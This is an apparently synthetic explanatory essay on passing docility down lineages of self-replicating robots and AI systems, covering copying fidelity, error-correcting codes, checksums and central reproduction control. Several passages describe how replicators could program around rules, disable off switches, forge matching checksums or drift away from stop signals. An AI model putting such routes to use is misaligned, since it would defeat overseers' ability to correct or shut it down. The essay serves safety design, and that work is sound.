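# Passing on docile dispositions across generations of AI systems and robots

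## What it means for a machine to inherit a disposition

A replicator is a machine or program that makes copies of itself, including its ability to copy. Engineers have drawn up plans for physical replicators since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for mining and building on the Moon. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that self-replicating programs first evolved in a computer in 1961, in a program named Darwin at Bell Labs. AI developers often make a new model by training an old one further, or by training a fresh one on text that an old one wrote.

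In each of these cases people can give the founding system a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The disposition at issue here is docility, the tendency to accept human instruction, correction and shutdown. Suppose a docile mining robot on the Moon builds copies of itself, and those copies build more, until there are a thousand. What makes the thousandth robot docile, when no human assembled or tested it?

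A generation is one step from a system to its successor, which may be a copy, a self-modified version or a newly trained system it helped to produce. A lineage is a chain of systems, each derived from the one before. A system can have thousands of descendants within a few generations. If every robot builds two others and keeps working, the population triples each generation and reaches 2,187 after seven. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, assume two offspring per generation for their lunar replicator and get about two million machines in thirteen generations. But if each robot builds one successor and then wears out, the thousandth descendant is a thousand steps from the founder. The risks differ between the two cases because copying errors accumulate with the number of steps, while competition between variants requires many machines alive at once.

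### The instructions and the machine that reads them

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann removed what had long seemed a logical obstacle to machines that copy themselves. Such a machine needs a description of itself, and because the description is part of the machine, the description seemed to need a description of itself, and so on without end. He solved this by using a single tape in two ways, which *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, treats as the fundamental feature of his scheme.

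A machine can copy itself, along with its own description, using three units. Unit A builds whatever machine a tape describes, B duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and C controls the other two. The tape that describes machine X is written φ(X). When the machine A + B + C is given the tape φ(A + B + C), A reads the tape and builds a second A + B + C. B duplicates the tape, and C inserts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on. The result is another A + B + C holding φ(A + B + C), just like the original. The tape never has to describe itself, because B copies it as a string of symbols.

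NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes the physical version of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up one part at a time, checks it against the tape, throws it back if it is wrong, and joins the right ones together. It then copies its tape onto the finished offspring's blank tape and activates the offspring. Von Neumann left this version informal. His rigorous proof concerns a machine on an endless checkerboard where each square is in one of 29 states.

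Biologists make the same division between the genotype, the instructions that a parent passes on, and the phenotype, the working machine and behaviour that those instructions produce. Living cells also use their instructions twice, to make proteins and to make more DNA, though von Neumann devised his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

A designer could make the machine docile by adding a unit D, such as a receiver that stops all work on a signal from Earth, and extending the tape to φ(A + B + C + D). An error in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, so the error goes no further. But unless the designer ties docility to the reproductive machinery, an offspring with an error in the description of D can still build and copy as well as its parent did, and it will pass the error on to its own offspring.

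The machinery that reads the tape offers no protection either, because it builds whatever the tape specifies. The NASA team compared this to a virus, which has no machinery of its own and gives a cell instructions that the cell follows until it bursts. A replicator can likewise produce offspring quite unlike itself and give them the instructions for making more of their kind.

The division between genotype and phenotype is also weaker in machines than in animals. An animal's brain cannot read or edit its DNA, but a self-replicating factory could change what it passes on because, as the NASA team pointed out, the program supplied at the start drives the machine's actions and is also accessible to its own intelligence.

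### Four routes from one generation to the next

The obvious way for a machine to pass on a disposition is to copy its code. For a neural network, that includes the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. Copying the weights passes on everything that depends on them, including docility and anything the parent has learned since it left its makers. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of self-replicating machines, raises the possibility of a parent that copies its "brain state" directly into its offspring after a lifetime of learning. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and most reject it for animals, but it is normal for software. A robot can therefore pass on learned changes that strengthen its docility, such as being more careful around people, as well as changes that weaken it, such as ignoring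 a faulty stop signal.

A disposition can also be passed on through training data. The parent system writes text, gives demonstrations or grades answers, and a new system learns from the results, even if it inherits none of the parent's code. The nearest human parallel is teaching, and *The Next Evolution* likewise includes learning between generations and cultural transmission among the options open to a designer of machines. The successor learns from a sample of the parent's phenotype, here its outputs, so it can acquire a disposition only to the extent that those outputs reflect it.

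People can also keep a written specification of how the system should behave and apply it afresh to each generation. Strictly speaking, the successor then inherits nothing from its predecessor. It can be docile even if the predecessor no longer is, provided the text has not changed and whoever applies it interprets it as before. But if the predecessor judges whether the new system's conduct fits the text, the successor again inherits from it, through those judgments.

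The remaining route is physical or environmental carry-over, which is easy to overlook because it bypasses the instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology, who suggests that a construction error in a robot arm may make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, although the blueprint has not changed. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their misfolding without any mutation in the DNA. Neither Phoenix nor Yudkowsky had observed this in a real replicator, but the mechanism is plausible for anything that makes its own tools. Surroundings matter too, because if a robot is docile partly because operators talk to it every day, offspring built from the same instructions may be less docile if they never meet an operator.

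Identical instructions do not guarantee identical machines, and checking the instruction tape will not reveal the differences if the tape is correct. Ellery and Eiben ran into a mild version of this problem in their own design. They want to fix the weights of the robots' neural circuits before launch, so that no machine can learn new behaviour on the Moon. But the circuits are analogue, and each comes out of manufacture slightly different, so the weights need some adjustment to compensate. They call this a quandary and leave it unresolved.

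### When copying becomes evolution

A population of machines needs more than copying to evolve. Freitas and Merkle give the conditions as stated by the biologist John Maynard Smith, who followed Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. The replicators must have multiplication, so that they produce more of the same kind; heredity, so that like produces like; and variability, so that heredity is slightly inexact. If some of the inherited differences then affect how many offspring a machine has or how long it survives, natural selection follows. Without variability, the replicators are only "units of selection"; one design may still crowd out another, but no new designs appear.

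None of the conditions requires intelligence or a wish to escape control. A lineage can lose its docility through selection simply because the machines that spend less time taking orders build more copies. Selection can also favor docility, if humans destroy every machine that disobeys. The outcome depends on which differences arise among the machines and who or what selects among them.

Ellery and Eiben classify the possibilities by whether a single factory builds all the machines or the machines build one another, and by whether the copies are identical or mutated.

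| | Centralised production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Conventional factory | Self-replicators without evolutionary variation |
| **Mutated copies** | EvoSphere | Self-replicators with evolutionary variation |

EvoSphere is Eiben's proposal for evolving real robots under supervision. The robots' genotypes may recombine without restriction, but only one "birth clinic" can turn a genotype into a working body. New robots then go to a nursery, where they learn to use their bodies, and only those that perform the desired function in a living arena may reproduce. If the operators dislike how the robots are evolving, they can close the clinic, which stops both reproduction and evolution but doesn't shut down the robots that already exist.

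For the Moon, Ellery and Eiben favour the upper right-hand cell. Central production would be safer, but it gives up exponential growth, the reason for wanting a replicator. They would use error-correcting codes to keep the copies identical, but they concede that some divergence in a growing population looks inevitable and that, on one reading, their measures slow evolution without halting it. The upper right-hand cell is therefore better understood as a limit that a good design approaches. A population that starts there will move towards the cell below unless something keeps removing the variants.

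In the April 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a related distinction for AI systems. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, one of their critics, accepts the distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and equates the first scenario with domestication and the second with going feral.

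For decades, researchers have evolved programs both by selecting which ones reproduce and by letting them replicate on their own. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) compares the first method to horse breeding. The researcher writes a fitness function, which scores each program automatically, and the highest-scoring programs reproduce. In the second method, programs copy themselves at their own pace without being scored, and the population grows and shrinks with births and deaths and sometimes dies out.

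The breeder and ecosystem scenarios do not cover the whole table. EvoSphere is clearly a breeder scenario, and mutating self-replicators left alone on the Moon would be an ecosystem, but the upper row fits neither, because without variation there is no evolution to steer. The two definitions also leave a gap between them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that an AI model might succeed by being reused, trained further or deployed because it performs better than another version. Thousands of separate users can make that selection. Each of them chooses deliberately, but nobody has set the overall criterion, and the definitions do not settle whether this amounts to human control.

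Ellery and Eiben suspect that in such halfway cases "partial control is more dangerous than no control", because it creates an illusion of safety. They hold this view "until the advent of further evidence", but it seems too strong as a general rule. A plant that screens out nine in ten disobedient robots is worse than no plant only if people relax their other precautions so much that they lose more safety than the screening adds.

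### What "reliable" could mean

An engineer who promises that docility will pass on reliably might mean, among other things, that most copies will be docile or that every copy will be. The second promise becomes much harder to keep as the robots multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that docility survives each act of copying with probability 0.999 and that a line which has lost it never gets it back. After seven generations of tripling, about 10 of the 2,187 robots will on average have lost their docility, leaving 99.5 per cent docile. But the chance that every robot is docile is only about 11 per cent, because all 2,186 acts of copying have to go right. Where one escaped replicator could found a population of its own, the relevant standard is that every copy is docile.

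A long chain of machines is unlikely to meet any standard of inheritance that relies on copying alone. If each step has a 0.999 chance of preserving docility, the chance that the latest machine is still docile after 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling as the chain grows. But suppose a line that loses docility can regain it, with a chance e of losing it at each step and a chance c of regaining it. In the long run, the share of generations with a docile machine settles at c / (c + e), which is 99 per cent when e is 0.001 and c is only 0.1.

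Pavel Luksha's scheme, as reported by Freitas and Merkle, describes each machine by its relevant characteristics, for instance two numbers x and y, and measures the distance between machines a and b as d(a, b) = √((xₐ − x_b)² + (yₐ − y_b)²). If s₀ is the founder, sₜ is the machine in generation t, and D is the largest acceptable variation, then d(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) can stay below D at every step while d(s₀, sₜ) grows without limit. Each machine then resembles its parent, but the last has little in common with the founder. This gradual, unintended change in a disposition over generations is called drift, and an inspector who compares each machine only with its immediate parent will never find it.

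Luksha's scheme includes a lineage that departs from its original form and occasionally returns to it, but he considered this only theoretically possible. That seems right for a lineage with nothing to guide it back. Human overseers could guide a lineage back by using a copy of the original they have kept, or by applying a specification to each generation.

Copying fidelity, the probability that a copy carries exactly its parent's instructions, differs from all of these probabilities. Many copying errors would not affect docility, and a trait can change even when the instructions are copied perfectly, as with the defective arm.

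### From Butler to the lunar factory

Samuel Butler raised this worry in "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He suggested that machines were evolving and that humans might end up as their servants. He thought this need not be unpleasant, since the machines would probably look after us for as long as they needed us to maintain and reproduce them. He seems to have thought that people could probably control machines' reproduction only by giving up technology altogether. Karel Čapek, in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, is the only early author *The Next Evolution* finds who engages significantly with the idea that humans might have some control over robots' reproduction. Von Neumann, who made the subject mathematical, said little about how a line of machines would evolve.

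The first detailed engineering treatment came from NASA. Freitas and Merkle trace it to 1977, when Stanley Sadin at NASA headquarters suspected that the agency was behind on computer science and robotics and asked Ewald Heer of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to organise a study group on machine intelligence. A summer study followed at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. One of its teams proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would build more factories from local materials. The team devoted part of its chapter to whether the machines would stay obedient.

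The team was pessimistic about that question. It quoted Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them, and remarked that they set out what is needed but not how to achieve it. A machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings could probably reprogram itself to some degree, and so could "program around" any rule its makers gave it. Hard-wiring the rules would not prevent this, because clever software can circumvent hardware and a machine that repairs itself can rewire itself. The team then considered leaving the obedience circuits out of the machine's stored description of itself, so that it would have no information about them. This fails too, because the computer scientist Richard Laing had shown that a machine can in principle reproduce by inspecting its own body, with almost no description to start from.

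The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent, conscious replicator. It added that such machines could learn right and wrong, as people do. It also made the rather important claim, without argument, that they would probably be more faithful to a moral standard than people are.

The team had more confidence in limiting the number of machines. The instructions could include a counter that tracks generations and ends replication at a preset one, and a remote signal from Earth could cut the main power supply of one factory or all of them. The counter is part of the genotype, so it works only as long as the machines copy it correctly. For small replicators (100 to 10,000 kilograms), the team thought that control might become almost physically impossible once the population was large, and it discussed predator machines as a remedy.

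The team also asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch. It concluded that the machine would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and reconfiguring its own hardware. It left open whether these four are sufficient. A designer could try to keep a replicator docile by leaving out one of them, since the replicator then probably could not work out how to stay switched on. But a remote factory needs self-inspection and reconfiguration to repair itself.

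The team worried about selection even among machines that were not clever. A factory that happened to concentrate on reproduction and neglect its other work would pass this trait to its offspring, which might soon dominate. The team thought that favouritism towards kin and false signals of kinship could spread the same way, without anyone programming them. It also wondered whether machines that had become so like us should still be under our command, or whether we ought to "quietly emancipate them".

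The practical recommendations were more modest. *Realization*, the chapter's section on carrying out the plan, recommends that the first mission studied in depth be fairly close to Earth, partly so that humans could intervene. In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, a follow-up from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Von Tiesenhausen (1982) wrote that the control system for a field of identical factories should stop the field's growth once it reaches the planned capacity and reprogram any unit in which a reproduction error has occurred. Reprogramming would let a lineage recover from an error, provided the control system can tell a mutated unit from a sound one.

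## Copying the instructions without error

Machines cannot evolve unless their inherited instructions differ. An engineer who has built one docile replicator could therefore try to keep its descendants docile by making every copy of the instructions exact. Freitas and Merkle, who write mainly about machines that build products molecule by molecule, call evolvability undesirable and treat suppressing variability as important to avoiding it. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, also advises against any replicator design that can survive mutation. Exact copying is convenient because it preserves the instructions that make the machine docile even if nobody knows which ones they are.

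### How accurate the copying must be

Suppose the tape holds L bits, and each bit has an independent chance R of coming out wrong in the copy. All L bits come out right with probability (1 − R)^L. When R is small, this is almost exactly

F = e^(−RL)

where F is the copying fidelity. Ellery and Eiben borrow the formula from biology, where R is the error rate per base pair of DNA. The product RL is the average number of errors in a copy, so a tape twice as long needs a copying process twice as accurate to reach the same fidelity.

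Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit as routinely achievable in space systems. For a tape of 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), that rate gives an RL of 1 and an F of about 0.37, so nearly two copies in three contain an error. Bacteria copy their DNA about as accurately, with one wrong nucleotide in 10⁹ according to the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005), but they have much less to copy. At 10⁻¹⁵, the rate Ellery and Eiben consider desirable, F for the same tape rises to 1 − 10⁻⁶, so about one copy in a million contains an error.

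That is still not quite good enough for their lunar plan. Their population formula, with two offspring per machine over thirteen generations, gives about 2.4 million machines, so about two of the copies would be faulty. But the formula adds up the populations of all the generations, so it counts a machine again in every generation it survives. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) counts each machine once and gets about 1.5 million (the exact figure is 3¹³, or 1,594,323), which still means one or two faulty copies. If those copies reproduce as fast as the others and pass on their errors, the final population will contain about 14 faulty machines on average. The average is this high because a faulty copy in an early generation, though unlikely, would have a very large number of descendants.

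Ellery and Eiben justify an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit by multiplying it by a population limit of a million, which gives the standard 10⁻⁹. This shows that any one bit will almost certainly be right in every machine. But the calculation leaves out the length of the tape, even though they say the required rate depends on it. At 10⁻¹⁵, copying a billion bits a million times will produce one error on average.

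A shorter tape may be the easiest improvement. Ellery proposes storing the instructions in core rope memory, where each bit is a wire that runs either through a magnetic ring (1) or around it (0). He puts its density at 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so 10⁹ bits would fill 400 cubic metres. A lunar machine would need a much shorter tape anyway. Ten million bits would fill 4 cubic metres, and at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the chance of even one faulty copy in the whole population would then be under 2 per cent.

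### Correcting errors

The simplest way to lower the error rate is to write every bit three times and take the majority. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability p, the vote fails only when two or three of them are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p² when p is small. Voting reduces an error rate of 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, well below the rate that Ellery and Eiben ask for.

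| Error rate per bit | Fidelity for 10⁹ bits | Average faulty copies in 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (typical of spacecraft communications) | practically 0 | all of them |
| 10⁻⁹ (routinely achievable in space) | 0.37 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻¹⁵ (desirable) | 0.999999 | 2.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ (10⁻⁹ with a three-way vote) | 0.999999997 | 0.007 |

Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, as in the Space Shuttle's computers. An error then gets through only if at least three of the five are wrong. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the chance of this is about 10p³, so an error rate of 10⁻⁶ falls to about 10⁻¹⁷.

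The machine has to vote in every generation and write the winning value into all three copies. Suppose p, the chance of miscopying a bit in one generation, is 10⁻⁶ and a chain runs for 1,000 generations. If the machines copy the three versions separately and vote only at the end, each version of a bit has about a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong by then, and the vote fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶. If every generation votes and repairs the copies, the probability of failure over the whole chain is 3 × 10⁻⁹.

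These calculations assume that errors occur independently in each copy, which would not hold if the copying process itself were faulty. Such faults are common in Avida, a computer world in which small programs compete for memory and processor time to copy themselves. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, re-examined a billion random programs, each fifteen instructions long, and found 75 that could replicate. Of these, 53 miscopied themselves in the same way every time, even with the mutation rate set to zero. Their code made them write instructions in the wrong place, which often left one or two blank instructions at the start of the offspring. Three copies made by such a routine would all contain the same mistake, so the vote would not correct it.

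Repetition also triples the memory needed. A parity bit takes much less. The machine adds one bit to each group to make the number of ones even. For example, 1011 has three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If a single bit then flips, the count becomes odd, which reveals an error but not which bit is wrong. If two bits flip, the count stays even and the error goes unnoticed.

Several overlapping parity checks can locate the error. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three parity bits to every four data bits and puts them at positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word. The parity bit at position 1 makes the number of 1s even over positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The one at position 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one at position 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The data 1011 becomes 0110011. If the sixth bit flips, the checks at 2 and 4 fail while the check at 1 passes, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the wrong bit.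 But if two bits flip, the same procedure flips a third bit that was correct, leaving three errors in the word.

This is a block code, which turns each block of k data bits into a longer word of n bits. The number of errors a block code can correct depends on its Hamming distance d, the smallest number of positions in which two valid words differ. It can correct e errors if d is at least 2e + 1, because the damaged word is then still closer to the original than to any other valid word. The Hamming code has a distance of 3, so it corrects one error.

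Spacecraft use stronger codes. A common one is a Reed–Solomon code that works on eight-bit symbols instead of single bits. It adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols and can correct any 16 bad symbols per block, so a burst of damage to neighbouring bits does less harm than the same number of scattered errors. It adds only about 14 per cent to the length, against 200 per cent for triple copying. Ellery and Eiben point out that engineers can reach any error rate they like by repeatedly nesting one code inside another, if they use more memory. The extra memory is manageable because the resources needed grow linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. A designer who knows which instructions produce docility could also use nesting to protect them more than, for example, the instructions for paintwork.

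### Stopping a faulty copy

Error correction still leaves a few faulty tapes, and the engineer cannot tell which they are. Freitas and Merkle would therefore include a checksum in the replication program. A checksum is a short number computed from the whole tape so that almost any change to the tape changes the number. The machine computes it for the new tape and compares it with the correct value. If the two differ, construction halts, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

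A checksum of b bits misses about one in 2^b random errors, or one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. Only one or two faulty copies are expected on the Moon, so the chance that any of them passes a 32-bit check is below one in a billion.

Detecting errors can even make up for correcting them poorly. When F is 0.37, a machine needs 2.7 attempts on average to produce a correct tape, and it can erase each failure and try again. Repeated failures are tolerable when the machine is only copying a tape, but they would be ruinous if it built a new factory around each tape before checking it.

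A checksum over the whole tape also protects the docility unit that a designer might add to von Neumann's machine, because an error in the unit's description then prevents reproduction just as an error anywhere else on the tape would. This is probably the strongest argument for exact copying.

The comparison needs a correct value that can be trusted. If each machine computes that value from its own tape, a parent whose tape has changed since it was built, for instance through radiation, will pass the change on with a matching checksum. Fixing the founder's value in the hardware of every machine is safer. An error in that stored value does no harm, because the machine then rejects all its copies and has no offspring. Ordinary magnetic core memory can also introduce errors, because each reading erases the contents and the machine must rewrite them. Core rope memory avoids this because it stores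 data in the path of its wires.

The check itself can break. A machine whose comparison circuit has failed will pass every tape, but if the tape is correct, its offspring will still get a working circuit. The failure becomes dangerous when the offspring's instructions for the check also contain a copying error, because nothing would then screen later descendants.

Checksums guard against accidental changes, but a machine that can deliberately edit its tape can also compute a new checksum to match. The NASA team expected a capable replicator to get around fixed rules in this sort of way. Engineers could instead use a digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key, and keep the key on Earth, though the machine might still rewire the circuit that checks the signature.

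### Designs in which changes are fatal

Freitas and Merkle add design rules to keep any error that does get through from leading to further evolution. One is that machines should not exchange instructions. Merkle had already advised in 1989 against giving artificial replicators sex, since swapping DNA is a critical part of even bacteria's ability to evolve. Suppose a machine becomes disobedient only after two changes to its tape, neither of which does anything alone. Both changes have to occur in the same line of descent unless machines can exchange instructions, in which case a machine with one change can get the other from a neighbour.

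The tape should also have a fixed length. A tape that can grow may keep all its working instructions and acquire extra ones, which can change without breaking anything. On a tape of fixed length, a new instruction has to overwrite an old one.

Freitas and Merkle also report a belief that greater redundancy in the genome makes a replicator more evolvable, which seems to conflict with Ellery and Eiben's use of five copies. While the vote works, the extra copies don't make the machine more evolvable, because the majority overrules any copy that changes. But if a machine loses its voting circuit and reads only one copy, the other four become spare material in which changes can accumulate.

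The most ambitious rule is that designs should be brittle, meaning that small changes to the instructions reliably produce a machine that doesn't work. Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argues that human designs already tend to be brittle. Organisms tolerate small changes because they evolved through them, while human designers make large jumps and end up with precise patterns that break easily. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) summarizes a similar argument by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. An evolving system must keep working and stay competitive after each small, uncoordinated change, whereas a designed system can go through intermediate versions that exist only on paper.

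A comment from the Foresight Institute identifies a gap in this argument. Replacing a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one requires new valves, fittings and supports, and ten separate mutations are unlikely to supply them all at once. But evolution acts on the instructions, and if they are highly compressed, one changed bit could alter the pipe and everything attached to it. Compression shortens the tape, which raises fidelity, but it may also make the remaining errors more likely to produce a working variant. Ellery and Eiben similarly note that instructions for a process of growth tolerate mutation better than instructions that specify each part directly. A designer who wants brittleness should therefore accept a longer tape that specifies each part.

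Readers of Futurismic also raised objections. One had found that some programs still largely work after random deletions from their source code. Another complained of a double standard, since people say that an organism tolerates a change if it survives and reproduces, but that a machine fails if it does its job less than perfectly. This matters for docility because, in evolutionary terms, a replicator that smelts badly and ignores Earth has survived the change if it still copies itself.

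Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited the design against the mutations that are likely to occur. A tape of 10⁹ bits has a billion single-bit changes to test and about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of changes. In Avida, at least, researchers generally have to run a program to find out whether it replicates, because reading the changed instructions is not enough. Such an audit looks hopeless for a large machine. Engineers would do better to show that the checksum works, because a working checksum makes nearly every change fatal, whatever the change would otherwise have done.

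*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) provides some experimental evidence on how common unevolvable replicators are. The researchers generated three billion random Avida programs, a billion each at lengths of 8, 15 and 30 instructions, and found 170 that could produce offspring able to reproduce in turn. They let each one evolve for 1,000 generations in ten separate populations of 3,600. Most more than doubled their fitness, which here depends on copying speed. About 3 per cent did not, and the researchers called these "evolutionary sterile".

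Ellery and Eiben cite the experiment as a sign that engineers might design replicators whose mutations are all dysfunctional, but it gives them only modest support. A program counted as sterile if it improved less than twofold in 1,000 generations, which doesn't show that every mutation was fatal. About 97 per cent of the replicators did evolve, so a designer who takes no precautions should expect evolvability. A second test, in which the researchers rewarded programs for performing nine logical operations, is more encouraging for the designer. The standard ancestor, which a human wrote, did worst, evolving new abilities in only one population out of ten, while all 58 random replicators of length 15 evolved at least one in at least one run. But the ancestor is a single program, and nobody had designed it to resist evolution.

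In the follow-up study, LaBar and colleagues sorted nearly all of their 75 replicators into two classes by how they copy themselves. One class was better at speeding up its copying and the other at acquiring new abilities. A lunar robot could lose its docility either by cutting the time it spends listening for orders, which would speed up its copying, or by developing some new behaviour. A design that resists one kind of evolution may therefore still be open to the other.

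LaBar and colleagues suggest that brittle replicators, which cannot tolerate mutation, might also lose out to others that can exploit it. This would not matter if every machine on the Moon were brittle, but a single variant that tolerated mutation could have the advantage.

### Defects that bypass the instructions

None of these methods can catch the defects that Phoenix and Yudkowsky describe, such as a badly made arm that builds arms with the same fault. Codes, votes and checksums compare instructions, which are correct in these cases.

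How far such a defect spreads depends on how often offspring inherit it. Suppose each offspring of a defective machine inherits the defect with probability h, and every machine builds two offspring per generation and keeps working. The number of defective machines then grows by a factor of 1 + 2h per generation, while the whole population triples. If h is one half, a line started by one defective machine would contain about 8,000 defective machines out of 1.6 million after thirteen generations. The defective share falls even as the number rises, and it holds steady only if h is 1 or the defect helps the machines reproduce.

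Gradual errors are more worrying for docility. Suppose each robot has a receiver for the stop signal and tunes its offspring's receiver by comparing it with its own, with a small random error each time. If the typical error in one generation is σ, the typical error after n generations is σ√n, or about 32σ after 1,000 generations. Eventually a robot may be unable to detect the signal, although its tape still contains a perfect description of the receiver.

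The remedy is to measure each new part against a standard that does not come from the parent. The receiver could be tuned to a signal broadcast from Earth, which would keep the error near σ however many generations were built. Machinists can make a flat plate without a flat original by grinding three plates against one another in turn. Where no such method exists, the machines would have to carry gauges from Earth or make their own, and the ones they make can inherit errors too. The rate of such defects probably depends on the manufacturing process.

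### Identical machines that behave differently

Two machines with exact copies of the instruction tape and sound parts may still behave differently because they have learned different things. Freitas and Merkle treat learning from the environment as a key component of evolvability. They think safety falls as replicators gather information from more diverse sources and pass on more versatile memories.

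Ellery and Eiben would prevent the robots from learning by fixing the weights of their neural networks. Engineers would train the networks on Earth and store the weights in each robot's memory, and a 3D printer would turn them into fixed analogue circuits. Ellery and Eiben have demonstrated a two-neuron circuit of this kind that steers a small desktop robot around obstacles. Ellery had also explored circuits that learn while they operate, but the two deliberately leave them out. The robots could receive messages but not send them, so they could not pool their computing power. The error-correcting codes that protect the other instructions would also protect the weights, because both are stored in the same memory.

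This approach has considerable drawbacks. The analogue circuits still need some tuning after manufacture. One compromise would be to adjust each circuit once against fixed test signals and then lock it, although the machines would also have to build the test equipment. Fixed weights also stop a robot from adapting to a worn joint or unfamiliar ground. The demonstration also falls far short of what a factory needs. Ellery and Eiben take the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as a possible guide to the minimum network size.

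Fixed weights also don't guarantee the same behaviour in new surroundings, because they fix the response to each input but the inputs change. A robot that has learned on Earth to stop for a person in a white spacesuit may not stop for one in an orange suit, and if it doesn't, neither will any of its million copies. However, when machines are identical, finding a fault in one reveals it in all of them. Exact copying is already routine for software, so changing inputs are most of the remaining problem there. Two copies of a language model with the same weights can act differently when people give them different text.

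Exact copying also conflicts with one part of docility, accepting correction, because a code that restores the original instructions will undo improvements as well as errors. If the founder has a flaw that its makers discover ten generations later, the safeguards will have preserved it in every descendant, and with core rope memory someone would have to rewire each machine. The makers could provide an authorised way to change the instructions, but they would need to protect it against faults and misuse, since any change made through it would be copied just as exactly.

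Ellery and Eiben also consider a looser scheme, in which machines could learn or evolve within limits. Designers might build some knowledge into a network before it starts to learn, or write a more prescriptive fitness function. Ellery and Eiben doubt that such limits would hold, and so warn of an illusion of control. The warning applies to error correction too, and they back up the codes with other safeguards, such as control over scarce materials. Operators can plan for a known failure rate of one copy in a million, but they have only an illusion of control if they mistake it for the rate at which machines stop obeying. The copying failure rate leaves out badly made parts and every situation in which a machine with perfectly copied instructions does the wrong thing.

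## Controlling which machines may reproduce

Even with error-correcting codes, a few machines may come out faulty, and a faulty machine that can reproduce may have thousands of descendants. Engineers can limit the damage by holding back something that every new machine needs. A robot that stops taking orders then cannot reproduce, and the problem ends when it wears out.

Some proposals have engineers withhold the equipment that builds bodies, the instructions or a raw material, while others cap the number of generations. These controls limit reproduction without making machines more docile. They are meant for cases where docility has already failed, so they have to work even when the machines no longer cooperate.

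### Central reproduction

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) argues that robots should reproduce only in a reproduction centre, where 3D printers and automated assembly equipment make the offspring. Operators can then count the robots, limit how many the centre builds in a day, test each one before releasing it, and shut the centre down. EvoSphere puts this idea into practice with a birth clinic, a nursery and an arena. These correspond to construction, infancy and maturity, the stages of robot life in *The Triangle of Life* (Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013).

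Reproduction begins on a computer, where software mixes the genotypes of two parent robots at random or mutates the genotype of one. Operators can inspect the new genotype and delete it before the clinic builds anything. If they approve it, robot arms collect the printed body parts, add ready-made components such as batteries and motors, and assemble the robot. The clinic then installs the control software and switches the robot on.

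Inspecting the genotype is easy but probably reveals little, since even in Avida researchers generally have to run a program to see what it does. Testing the finished robot is more informative. But a robot that has just left the clinic has not yet learned to use its body, and it may learn something unwelcome in the nursery. Testing the robot as it leaves the nursery would catch that, but not what it learns later in the arena.

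If one new robot in a hundred is disobedient and the tests catch nine in ten of these, about one released robot in a thousand will be disobedient. That share need not grow, because the robots cannot build others. But EvoSphere selects parents by how well they do their jobs, and a robot that ignores interruptions may do its job very well. If the operators let it become a parent, its genotype goes back to the clinic and the share of disobedient robots can rise.

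For this reason, Eiben and colleagues think it is risky to rely on designers installing values in the first robots, a process the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "value loading". Designers might, for example, give robots no inclination to reproduce outside the centre. Eiben and colleagues see merit in this, but only if someone verifies that each new robot still has these values. They say this requires new technology to combine unchangeable values with features that can evolve, and thorough screening of "newborn" robots.

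They would also like to predict where evolution is heading, so that operators could intervene early. They concede that this is not possible for real robots in a changing environment, although a prediction can be useful without being right in every detail, as weather forecasts are.

### How far physical robots have come

Most research on robot evolution takes place in simulation. In 2000, the GOLEM project evolved robot bodies and controllers on a computer, then built the result. *Robot Evolution* lists GOLEM among the field's landmarks, along with a 2005 system of modular robots, based on units called Molecubes, that could build replicas of themselves. These robots had no genotype and produced only identical copies, so they could not evolve. In 2015, a semi-automated system in Cambridge built robots from genotypes, but it built and tested them one at a time, and the population never exceeded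 one.

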